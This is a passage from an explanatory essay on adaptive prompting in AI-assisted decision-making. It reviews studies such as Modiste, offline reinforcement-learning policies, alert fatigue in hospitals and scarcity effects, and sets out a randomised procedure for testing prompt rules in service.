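One version of Modiste looks up the user's eight past cases that are most similar to the current one. Suppose the doctor saw the aid's advice in five of them and made one mistake, and worked without it in the other three and made two. Her estimated error rate is 20% with the advice and 67% without it, so Modiste shows the advice. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, so Modiste chooses the form of support at random for the first 25 decisions and for about a tenth of decisions after that. A second version fits a linear relationship between the features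 of a case and the user's errors, and favours forms of support whose effects are still uncertain.

### Putting a price on help

Help can be expensive, so the 2023 version of the method chooses the form of support with the lowest value of

λ × e + (1 − λ) × c.

Here e is the user's estimated error rate with that support on this kind of case, c is the penalty for using the support, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much errors count relative to that penalty. Suppose a user is wrong 30% of the time without help, which has no penalty, and 10% of the time with an AI's answer, which has a penalty of 0.1. If λ is 0.5, the two options score 0.15 and 0.10, so the system shows the answer. If λ is 0.2, they score 0.06 and 0.10, so it doesn't.

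Few designers could say what λ should be, so Bhatt and colleagues instead looked for the lowest-cost rule whose error rate was within five percentage points of the best the user could achieve. In the 2025 version of the paper, they dropped the cost and minimised errors alone. Such a rule would choose a four-minute discussion over a one-minute pause for any gain in accuracy, however small.

The algorithm chose between having users work alone and showing them an AI's answer or, in one task, other people's votes. None of these options was a prompt to think. A designer could add a pause or a counter-argument as an option without changing the algorithm, though either would take up the user's time.

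### What Modiste learned

Bhatt and colleagues first tested the 2023 method on simulated users, some of whom had error rates estimated from real people. In one task, the simulated users answered quiz questions in four subjects, either alone or with a language model's answer. The table shows error rates near the end of the session for three of them. The "rule from others" is a majority vote among the rules learned for other people.

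| Simulated user | Always sees the AI's answer | Rule from others | Own learned rule | How often the learned rule shows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does best alone | 21% | 13% | 17% | 30% |
| Could do best with ideal support | 9% | 35% | 12% | 80% |
| Does worst even with ideal support | 42% | 53% | 46% | 60% |

The rule from other people worked well for the first user and badly for the other two, which is the main argument for learning each user's rule separately. But for the second and third users, the learned rule was three or four points less accurate than always showing the AI's answer, though it saved some of the cost of help. Even these results slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers ran it with 21 values of λ for each simulated user and reported the best result, and a real doctor can't be put through the same cases 21 times.

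In the trial with real people, ten participants used each version of Modiste to answer 60 quiz questions. The language model was right on 87–91% of the questions about biology, computer science and foreign policy, but on only 29% of those about mathematics, because the researchers had made it less accurate where they expected people to manage without help. In a second task, which used photographs of animals, the researchers blurred every animal except the birds. They made the AI correct about deer and cats, and made the human votes informative about other animals.

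Modiste helped people whose best form of support varied by topic. For people who were better off with one form throughout, it eventually chose that form, which a fixed rule would have provided from the start. Its first 25 choices were random, so these people would get randomly chosen support for two fifths of the quiz. The cases where each kind of help was useful were also unusually distinct in these tasks, so a rule for real diagnoses would probably take longer to learn.

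The learned rules worked less well for participants who relied on the AI poorly. Quiz participants who scored higher on a measure of sensible reliance tended to make fewer errors under the final rule (correlations of −0.47 and −0.59 for the two versions). With ten people per version, neither correlation would be statistically significant. Part of the relationship also comes from how reliance was measured, because agreeing with a correct AI answer both raises the reliance score and lowers the error rate.

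### When the user changes

One participant wrote of the AI that "sometime I trusted it too much, instead of thinking the answer through". Modiste can't represent this kind of change in trust, because it assumes that a user who gets the same support on the same case always has the same chance of being wrong.

The doctors that Srinivasan and Thomason studied accepted wrong diagnoses about three times as often when their trust was high. Suppose Modiste learns about a doctor in her first month, while she is sceptical. Showing her the aid's advice does little harm even when it is wrong, so Modiste learns to show it. By the third month she trusts the aid and accepts three times as many wrong diagnoses when she sees its advice. Modiste's estimates still include her cautious decisions from the first month, so they understate the current risk of showing her the advice.

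The designer could add a trust rating to the features of each case, so that Modiste relies only on decisions the user made at similar levels of trust, or the software could discard old decisions. Either change leaves fewer cases for each estimate, which already uses only eight neighbours.

A bandit also ignores how its current choice affects the user later. If the aid shows the doctor ten correct diagnoses of easy cases, each choice looks good by itself, but together they may raise her trust just before a hard case that the aid gets wrong. Reinforcement learning can account for such effects.

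### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns the value of each action in each state, counting the immediate reward and the value of the next state. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues applied it to a task modelled on choosing a treatment (*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Participants read about a fictional person and decided which of two sets of exercises suited that person better. For instance, an obese 31-year-old cook wanted to lose weight and become more flexible, which favoured the set with pilates over the one with rope skipping.

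The state had five parts:

| Part of the state | Possible values |
|---|---|
| User's need for cognition | Low, high |
| What decides the question | Intensity, goal, safety, medical condition |
| AI's recommendation | Right, wrong |
| User's record on questions of this kind | Low, high |
| User's score on three unaided questions at the start | Low, high |

This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each, the system could offer no help, show an explanation without a recommendation, show an explanation with a recommendation, or show both only if the user clicked a button. The button is one of the three forcing designs from the 2021 experiment with photographs of meals. An explanation alone might point out that pilates supports flexibility, leaving the user to work out which set to choose.

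The reward for each action was

r = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d.

Here p is 1 if the user answered the current question correctly and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if she later answered a test question of the same kind correctly without help. (The symbols p, r and d have different meanings in the prompting formula.) Setting λ to 0 rewards accuracy now, and setting it to 1 rewards learning.

The researchers chose offline learning, which means that the software learns from a fixed set of past decisions before anyone uses the finished policy. They collected these decisions from 142 people, who saw a partly random mixture of the four kinds of help on 24 questions each. The software then went through the records 200 times. After each decision, it updated its estimate Q of the value of action a in state s:

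Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The user is in state s′ at the next question, and "max" selects the best action there. γ sets how much future rewards count. α sets how far one result moves the estimate, starting at 0.1 and shrinking with each pass through the data.

Suppose the software rewards accuracy, and its current estimate for showing a recommendation in some state is 0.60. The next participant in that state sees the recommendation and answers incorrectly, so the reward r is 0. Buçinca and colleagues set γ to 0 when rewarding accuracy, so the new estimate is 0.60 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.60) = 0.54. A correct answer would have raised it to 0.64. After many updates, the estimate settles near the share of correct answers, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate in each state.

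When rewarding learning, they set γ to 0.99. If the estimate is 10, the reward is 1 and the best action in the next state is worth 9.5, the new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 9.5 − 10), or about 10.04. The values are larger because each is the sum of rewards over all the remaining questions.

Setting γ to 0 removes the term for future rewards and turns the problem back into a contextual bandit, but one trained on logged data instead of live experiments. Only the policy for learning took future rewards into account, so the policy that worked, the one for accuracy, did so without them.

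### What the policies did

When the AI was right, the policies for accuracy mostly showed the recommendation with its explanation, and sometimes the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, the policy for people with a high need for cognition usually offered no help. The one for people with a low need for cognition either offered no help or showed the button.

The button surprised the researchers, who had expected it to make people curious. In the logged data, participants with a low need for cognition clicked it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. For the first group, being shown the button was therefore almost the same as getting no help. The software had learned to keep wrong advice from people by showing them a button they were unlikely to click.

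The policies for learning differed more between people with a low need for cognition and people with a high one. Those with a low need saw explanations without recommendations, or the button, more often. The policies did not visibly depend on whether the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because the explanations were true even when the recommendation was wrong. For example, the AI might wrongly recommend running to someone who wanted flexibility, but she could still learn from the explanation that running makes the most of the intensity she can manage.

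### The two experiments

The first experiment tested three policies on 316 people: the one for accuracy, the one for learning, and a constant policy that showed the recommendation and explanation on every question. The policy for accuracy led to significantly better decisions than the constant policy, both for people with a low need for cognition (p = 0.01) and for those with a high need (p = 0.0003). The published statistics imply differences of roughly 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations in people's average scores. Under the policy for accuracy, participants with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI alone (15 of 21 questions) and 59% for people alone.

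The second experiment, with 964 people, added a policy that always showed only explanations, one that chose help at random, and one that weighted accuracy and learning equally. The accuracy-focused policy again did significantly better than all three policies that didn't adapt. This time, participants with a low need for cognition did better than the AI alone (77% against 73%).

The results for learning were much weaker. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition scored higher on the final test under the policy for learning than under the policy for accuracy (p = 0.02), but no higher than people who had simply seen every recommendation. Those with a high need for cognition learned about equally under every policy. In the second experiment, the six policies did not differ significantly in their effect on learning in either group. Buçinca and colleagues had cut the number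 of questions with help from 21 to 15 to make room for a longer test, and they suspect this gave participants too little practice.

Learning and accuracy can also conflict. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more when they always saw explanations alone than when they always saw recommendations too (p = 0.04). But they also over-relied more (p = 0.04), meaning they more often answered wrongly when the AI's help was wrong. Perhaps they thought about the misleading explanations and found them convincing. If so, prompting people to think harder about the AI's help may not protect them when that help is wrong.

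### How much the learning added

Harvard's engineering school says in its press release about this work that the system accounts for the AI's confidence. In the experiments, this part of the state recorded whether the AI was actually right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The trial that withheld advice from over-reliers used the same shortcut, so the gain in accuracy again comes largely from hiding advice already recorded as wrong.

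Even with this advantage, the policies fell well short of what was possible. In the first experiment, someone who followed every correct recommendation and scored 59% on the remaining questions would have reached 88%, but the better group reached 75%. Participants presumably rejected some correct recommendations, and sometimes saw only an explanation when a recommendation would have helped more.

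The experiments also didn't test a simple hand-written rule that shows the recommendation when the AI is right and hides it when the AI is wrong. The learned policies for accuracy were close to this rule, so the rule might have done just as well without data from 142 people. A fair test of learning would compare the learned policy with the best rule a designer could write, with both using the same realistic estimate of the AI's uncertainty.

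### Adding the stakes

Neither method takes the stakes into account. Modiste counts every wrong answer as a loss of 1, and Buçinca and colleagues gave every right answer the same reward. None of the five parts of their state describes how much harm a mistake would do. "Safety" and "medical condition" come closest, but they only identify the fact that makes one set of exercises better.

Adding the stakes to the state alone would not be enough. The software could then learn that a user behaves differently on important decisions, but it would still treat one mistake in an important case as no worse than one in a trivial case. The stakes also have to enter the reward, for example as

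r = −L if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, minus c if the system prompted the user.

For the buyer at the invented firm, L is the loss from choosing the worse supplier and c is $2 of her time. Suppose her error rate is 8% without a prompt and 7.1% with one. This difference of 0.9 points is the one that the formula gives for the trusting buyer. With no weight on the future, the values are:

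| | No prompt | Prompt | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large order, L = $5,000 | −$400 | −$357 | Prompt, by $43 |
| Small order, L = $50 | −$4.00 | −$5.55 | No prompt, by $1.55 |

The gains and losses are the same as before, but the designer no longer has to estimate separately how often the aid is wrong, how often the buyer accepts wrong advice, and how the prompt affects her acceptance of right and wrong advice. The software needs only her error rate with and without the prompt. If accepting wrong advice is worse than rejecting right advice, it needs a separate rate for each kind of error.

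Large losses make the estimates unstable, however. If the current value of a prompt on a large order is −$357 and the buyer then makes a mistake, an update with α at 0.1 lowers the value to about −$822, a change of more than ten times the $43 that separates the two options. Learning the error rates first and then multiplying them by the loss is steadier and gives the same values on average. The software can then learn from small orders too, if the buyer responds to prompts in the same way whatever the stakes. There is reason to doubt this, because Johnson's participants over-relied more when the stakes were raised.

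### How much data a rule needs

The 142 people in the logged data made 3,408 decisions, or about 13 for each combination of the 64 states and four kinds of help. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the combinations that matter most for over-reliance had fewer than seven decisions each. A success rate estimated from seven decisions is typically off by almost 20 percentage points. The broad pattern in the policies is more believable than the choice for any single state because it draws on data from many states.

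Distinguishing two levels of stakes would double the number of combinations to 512, of which 256 would be high-stakes. If one decision in 100 were high-stakes, the same data would contain 34 high-stakes decisions, so most of those 256 combinations would have no data.

Even a simpler question would take too much data to answer. To reliably detect the buyer's improvement from 8% to 7.1%, the firm would need about 13,500 large orders with the prompt and as many without it. At 20 large orders a month, that would take more than a century. A prompt can be well worth showing on large orders even though no single buyer will ever place enough of them to prove it.

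The firm could pool data from many buyers, or from other firms. But in Bhatt and colleagues' simulations, rules learned from other people suited most new users badly. They suggest starting with such a rule and adjusting it to the individual, which seems the most practical compromise. For the rarest and most serious cases, there may never be enough data to adjust the rule, in which case the designer will have to set it by hand.

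Learning the rule also requires data from cases with and without a prompt. If a hospital has always prompted its doctors about meningitis, its records can't show what they would have done otherwise. It would have to omit the prompt at random, perhaps for one patient in ten, just as Modiste makes one in ten of its choices at random. Omitting a prompt is easier to defend when the patient has a sore throat than when meningitis is possible. Buçinca and colleagues chose offline learning partly because live trial and error could be unsafe, but their logged data also came from random choices, made in a setting where nobody could get hurt. A hospital could similarly collect data with fictional patients, provided doctors treated them as they treat real ones.

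### Explaining a learned rule

A policy with 64 states fits in a table that the user could read. When the system hides a recommendation because the aid is uncertain, it could show her that reason. The nearest-neighbour version of Modiste could show her the eight earlier cases behind its choice, with her own mistakes marked. The linear version would be harder to explain. In the experiments, both versions represented each quiz question by two coordinates, which an algorithm had compressed from 1,536 numbers describing the text, and a weight on such a coordinate would mean nothing to a doctor.

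Designers may be reluctant to explain a rule to users even when it is easy to understand. Here, they would have to say that the system offers the button to people who score low on a personality test because those people rarely press it. Buçinca and colleagues warn that employers could use such scores to discriminate against staff. They want users to decide which facts about them the system may track and to set its objective, so that a manager who cares only about today's accuracy can't impose that goal on someone who wants to learn.

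Withholding help needs more justification than adding a pause, because the user can't overrule a system that hides its advice. Bhatt and colleagues expect that organisations may have to explain to users why they can't see a model's output. As a milder alternative, they suggest hiding the output behind a click, so the user could still choose to see it. The software could also learn from whether she clicks, though a click would show only that she wanted the advice, not whether she was right to want it.

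## What repeated prompting does to users, and how to test a rule in service

A doctor who thinks hard about the first counter-argument she sees may click past the fiftieth. She may also behave differently in cases where no prompt appears. A rule that works well in a one-hour experiment can work badly after a year in a hospital, so the designer needs a way to check whether it still works.

### Habituation

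Habituation, in which people respond less to something because they have seen it many times, is a familiar worry in computer security. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) cite research linking repeated or vague security warnings to reduced attention, but give no figures. They built a browser extension that flags possible problems in a chatbot's replies, such as invented facts or flattery, and tested it on 45 people. Their study couldn't measure habituation because participants saw the warnings for only a week and could earn up to $40 extra for rating them.

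Hospitals have better measurements because their software records each alert and the doctor's response. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite earlier work in which clinicians overrode 49–96% of alerts. They distinguish two meanings of "alert fatigue". In cognitive overload, a doctor gets so many alerts that she can't sort the useful ones from the rest. In desensitisation, a particular alert loses its effect as she gets used to it. Removing useless alerts should help with overload, while changing an alert's appearance might help with desensitisation.

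Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas by analysing three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York. The records included almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders they received.

Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder for the same patient within a year. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no visible difference.

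The first of these results is large enough that extra reminders could reduce the number a clinician acts on. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If she accepted 20% of them, she would act on 0.64 per visit. A clinician who received 4.2 would accept about 14%, or 0.59 per visit. But this result comes from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment. Clinicians who get more reminders have different patients, and the researchers' adjustment for how many conditions the patients had may not have removed all of the difference.

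Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no sign of desensitisation, since acceptance did not decline. This evidence is limited, because the clinicians were already receiving about 4,000 reminders a year and may have been used to the format. Monthly averages would also hide a drop in the first week or two. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

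### Do rarer prompts keep their effect?

Evidence from hospitals is not very encouraging for adaptive prompting, which could give users less chance to get used to prompts by showing fewer of them. When Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore removed about three quarters of its drug interaction alerts, doctors still accepted less than 4% of the rest. Ancker and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

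A prompt's usefulness may matter more than its rarity. *When not to help* (2025) models a user whose willingness to follow advice depends on how useful past advice seemed. If prompts work the same way, making a usually pointless prompt rare will not preserve its effect, and a common prompt that often catches mistakes may keep working. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. One participant felt no fatigue, but only because the alerts were too poor to rely on. A lack of complaints can therefore mean that users have stopped paying attention.

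A sensible first step is to remove repeats, which made up about a quarter of the reminders in New York. If the doctor has already considered the argument against dengue for this patient, she gains little from reading it again the next day, unless a new test result has arrived.

### Spillover to cases without a prompt

A prompt can also change what users do when they don't see it. Collins and colleagues tested a rule that required an extra click on topics where the user had beaten a language model in a quiz. They randomly assigned 53 people to this rule and 47 to a version without the extra click. The rule applied to 49 of the 53 in mathematics, 42 in foreign policy, 12 in computer science and none in biology. Yet in all four topics, this group asked for the model's answers significantly less often than the group without the rule.

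In biology, participants with the extra click underestimated the model more than those without it. The model got about 90% of the biology questions right, but the group with the extra click guessed 55% and the group without it guessed 60%. In both groups, 67% of participants' final answers were correct, though the experiment was too small to rule out that the extra click lowered accuracy by ten percentage points.

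Collins and colleagues suggest that participants may have generalised from the topics where the model was weak, or gained confidence in themselves. Participants in the group with the extra click estimated their own unaided score in biology at 48%, compared with 40% in the other group. Neither this difference nor the one in their guesses about the model is large enough to rule out chance. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. The prompt showed how many questions out of ten the model usually got right, which was three in mathematics. A participant who read this repeatedly might reasonably have doubted the model in general. If so, showing the model's good record in biology might have prevented the spillover with little downside.

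The experiment also shows why a test should include people who never see the prompt. If Collins and colleagues had given everyone the extra click on some topics and compared those with the rest, they would have missed part of its effect, because requests fell on both. They could detect this spillover only because 47 people never saw the prompt.

### Scarcity

Some adaptive systems give advice only some of the time, and people may follow advice more readily when they don't always get it. Noti and Chen found this in their experiment on decisions about criminal defendants. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, looked for the same effect in a task where participants chose medicines for sick aliens.

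The main test had 316 participants and lasted 20 minutes. Some participants always saw the AI's recommendation immediately, some always answered before seeing it, some had no AI, and some got a random mix of all three. Half of the participants had two timers, one for the whole session and one showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. Over-reliance here is the share of wrong or merely acceptable recommendations that the participant followed.

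| | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice always immediate | 41% | 59% |
| Always answered first | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 50% | 44% |

The figures for the random mix combine immediate advice with advice given after a first answer, so the researchers compared only the immediate advice to test the effect of scarcity. Without timers, participants followed poor immediate advice significantly more often when it came as part of the mix than when they got it every time (p = 0.001). They also answered faster, in 60 seconds compared with 76. With timers, neither difference appeared. Swaroop and colleagues think time pressure had already raised over-reliance, so scarcity did not raise it further.

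An earlier experiment with 159 people shows why designers can't rely only on tests in which users have plenty of time. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once they had worked with a timer, they kept working quickly in the blocks without one. A doctor may similarly carry habits from a hectic shift into a quiet one.

Scarcity may also affect people differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that users who considered themselves experts became less receptive to an AI that advised them continuously, but not to one that sometimes abstained. The paper attributes this difference to relief from the effort of evaluating every recommendation, not to mistakes in the advice. Users with low perceived expertise tended to accept less advice from an AI that sometimes abstained. A consultant and a trainee using the same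 aid could therefore react in opposite ways.

All three studies rationed advice, not prompts, so they don't show that people take rare prompts more seriously. They do reveal a risk for rules that delay advice in only some cases. When the rule classifies a case as safe, the doctor sees the advice at once. She may follow that advice, some of which will be wrong, more readily than if she always saw advice at once.

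### What a missing prompt means

Once the doctor knows that the aid interrupts her when something looks doubtful, she may take its silence as approval. She would be partly right, since with the detector in the earlier example, she was about to follow wrong advice in 4% of the moments without an alarm, compared with 10% overall. But those moments still included 30 of the 100 errors, and that number will rise if she checks less carefully when no prompt appears.

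Some systems make the approval explicit. The extension that Elangovan and colleagues built puts a green label reading "No issues detected" under a reply when its classifier finds nothing wrong. The classifier agreed with the researchers about whether a conversation contained a problem in 75% of test conversations. An independent person agreed with them in only 71%, so the task is hard, but users could easily assume a green label is more reliable than that. Every participant saw the same labels, so the study can't show whether the labels made people less careful than showing nothing would have.

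The spillover in biology suggests the opposite. Participants who got no extra click there used the model less, rather than taking the missing click as a recommendation to use it. But nobody had told them what a missing prompt meant. A hospital that trains its staff to expect a warning "when the aid is unsure" would also be teaching them that no warning means the aid is sure.

Users may also learn to avoid triggering the prompt. If it appears whenever the doctor changes her diagnosis to match the aid's, she can guess what the aid will say and enter that as her first answer. If she guesses correctly, the two answers match and the prompt doesn't appear. A buyer whose firm prompts her on orders above $1,000 can split a large order in two. In the study by Chen and Gero, one chatbot required at least 20 words. The researchers had noticed that this limit was easy to evade, so they included a check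 against padding, but participants still found ways past the check.

### The people who object most

The users who most need a prompt may be the least willing to tolerate one. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) watched six designers develop product ideas with a chatbot and interviewed them before and after. The chatbot first displayed its ideas normally. It then hid every second word, revealed the text one word at a time, and finally gave its ideas only as cryptic metaphors. One designer, who had copied the AI's normal output word for word, rejected all three obstacles and said she just wanted the ideas so she could move on. Others enjoyed them, and one compared the metaphors to a mini-game.

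This is the experience of one heavy user out of six, so it is only a reason to investigate the problem. Everyone met the obstacles in the same order, so a second designer who gave up on the metaphors may have been tired by then. The obstacles were also odd, and refusing to read a text with half its words missing doesn't show that someone would refuse a sensible question about a diagnosis. The 2021 experiment with photographs of meals suggests that people would accept such questions, because even those who disliked effortful thinking rated the forcing designs about as highly as plain explanations.

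Still, a designer has to allow for the possibility. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend letting users opt out, since people abandon tools when they can't avoid the obstacles. But if the users who rely on the tool most opt out, over-reliance among the remaining users will fall even if nobody has become more careful. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported negative effects, and in some cases hospital staff had deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms.

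### A test procedure

A designer can test for most of these effects during ordinary use if the aid randomly selects which users get a prompt. The test has four steps.

1. Run the rule silently. The software records when it would have prompted the doctor, but shows nothing.
2. Switch the prompts on, but randomly withhold some of those that the rule triggers.
3. Randomly show the prompt in some cases where the rule doesn't trigger it.
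4. In every case, record whether the doctor accepted wrong advice, whether she rejected right advice, how long she took, and whether she gave up on the aid.

Running a rule silently, without showing users its warnings, takes little effort and can expose a bad rule before it annoys anyone. Elangovan and colleagues ran their classifier this way for a week, and it flagged 43.2% of the chatbot's replies. A rule that fires that often is close to prompting every time. Many of the flags repeated the same concern over several replies in a row, and grouping these reduced the figure to 30.4%. In the second week, when users could see the warnings, the classifier flagged 43.9% of replies. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of the risks, but the problems the classifier looked for were no less common.

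Withholding the prompt in some cases where the rule fires shows whether it helps in those cases, and adding it in some cases where the rule doesn't fire shows what the rule misses. A rule is worth having only if the prompt does more good in the cases the rule selects than in the others, since otherwise choosing cases at random would work as well.

To count errors, the hospital needs to know which advice was wrong. It should follow up the same proportion of cases with and without a prompt, using reviewers who don't know which cases had one. If it relied on doctors to report their own mistakes, those who had just been prompted might report more of them.

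### Estimating the effect of a prompt

Suppose a group of hospitals employs 100 doctors like the one with 300 cases a month. Each changes her answer to match the aid's 46 times a month, so together they make about 10,000 switches in a little over two months. As before, either the aid's answer or the doctor's first answer is right. The rule fires on 2,000 of the switches. The hospitals show the prompt for a random 1,000 of these and a random 1,000 of the other 8,000, and any switch without a prompt stands.

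| | Switches | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fired, prompt shown | 1,000 | 300 | 30 | 33% |
| Rule fired, prompt withheld | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 40% |
| Rule didn't fire, prompt shown | 1,000 | 128 | 42 | 17% |
| Rule didn't fire, no prompt | 7,000 | 1,190 | 0 | 17% |

Where the rule fired, the prompt stopped 100 wrong switches and caused 30 wrong rejections, so it reduced wrong decisions by seven percentage points. With 1,000 cases in each group, the true reduction could plausibly be from three to 11 points, or a slightly wider range if the prompt works better for some doctors than others. Where the rule didn't fire, the prompt prevented as many errors as it caused.

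If the hospitals had not randomly withheld some prompts, they could only have compared prompted cases, where 33% of decisions were wrong, with unprompted ones, where 17% were. They might have concluded that the prompt doubled the error rate, when the rule had picked out the harder cases.

According to estimates in the same table, the doctors would make 2,160 wrong decisions over 10,000 switches with no prompts, and 2,020 with either the rule or uniform prompting. Uniform prompting would require five times as many prompts as the rule. If each prompt takes 30 seconds, the doctors would spend about seven minutes on prompts for each error prevented under the rule, and about 36 minutes under uniform prompting.

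These estimates will be misleading if the hospitals leave out cases in which the doctor closed the aid to get rid of the prompt. Suppose this happened in 50 of the 1,000 triggered cases with a prompt, and 40 of those decisions were wrong. Leaving those cases out would lower the rate of wrong decisions with the prompt from 33% to 31%, making the prompt look better because some doctors had avoided it. The hospitals should include every case and group it by whether the software tried to show a prompt, whatever the doctor did next.

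Doctors might also take the absence of a prompt as approval, which could undo the rule's benefit. The 8,000 switches where the rule doesn't trigger a prompt include 1,360 wrong ones. If doctors made 10% more wrong switches there, that would add 136 errors, almost as many as the 140 that the rule prevents. This wouldn't show up in the table, because all 100 doctors know that the aid sometimes prompts them. To detect it, the hospitals would need a group of doctors who never get prompts and haven't been told to expect them.

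### Measuring a change over time

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials that included algorithmic assistance, of which only 51 dealt with how repeated use changes people's behaviour. They propose randomly assigning each user to have the assistance throughout, never have it, start partway through, or stop partway through. Their subject is advice, but the method applies equally well to prompts.

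Suppose the hospitals used such schedules and, after six months, compared the doctors' decisions in cases where the rule fired:

| Doctors | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Never prompted | 40% |
| Prompted for the first time this month | 32% |
| Prompted for all six months | 37% |
| Prompted for five months, then not | 39% |

A first prompt reduces wrong decisions by eight points, which Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect. The difference between the second and third rows is the habituation effect, here a loss of five points. Adding the two gives a total benefit of three points after six months of prompts. The last row shows whether the prompts taught the doctors anything lasting. These doctors are only one point better than doctors who never had prompts.

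Randomising each decision separately, as in the two-month test, can miss part of the habituation. If the hospitals withhold half of the triggered prompts, the doctors see only half as many as they would in normal service. If habituation grows in proportion to the number of prompts seen, only half of it will have developed after six months, and the test will show a benefit of 5.5 points instead of three. In the simple models that Wang and Baiocchi analyse, the long-run error is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the share of decisions with assistance. Withholding one prompt in ten would reduce the error to half a point, but the hospitals would then need many more cases for a precise estimate.

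The schedules avoid this error but need many users. In simulations where people increasingly agreed with the algorithm, the schedules were more accurate overall than randomising each decision once there were about 175 users if the change was strong, or about 3,700 if it was weak. In a simulation of alert fatigue, they needed about 5,800 users. A hospital with 100 doctors could instead randomise individual decisions for most of them and keep a small group who are never prompted. That group would give only a rough idea of the long-run effect, but enough to notice if most of the benefit has gone. Doctors also discuss their software, so it may be better to assign schedules to whole wards than to individual doctors.

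### When withholding a prompt is unacceptable

Withholding a prompt at random is fair only if nobody knows whether it helps. That is the case for many pauses and counter-arguments, which may cause as many errors as they prevent. But a warning that the patient is allergic to the drug just chosen gives the doctor a fact she may not have, and a hospital that hid it to collect data would expose the patient to a known danger. The same applies to warnings about drug combinations that nobody should take, and to a coding agent's request for permission to delete a company's live database.

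Serious stakes alone don't rule out a trial that withholds the prompt from some doctors, because showing it to everyone could also endanger patients. A generic "stop and think" message might, for example, lead doctors to reject correct diagnoses of meningitis. But patients bear the risk and haven't chosen to take part, so the hospital should have an ethics committee approve the trial and give an independent group the power to monitor the results and stop it. If early results clearly show that the prompt saves lives, withholding it is no longer acceptable.

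Showing extra prompts needs limits too, and the third step of the test should exclude emergencies.

If the hospital can't withhold the prompt from any doctor, it can still give each doctor one of two versions and compare them. It can use fictional patients, or planted commands that never run, as Anthropic did with its testers. If it can't install a new prompt everywhere at once, it can draw lots to decide which wards get it first. The wards that wait become the comparison group, and nobody loses a protection they already had.
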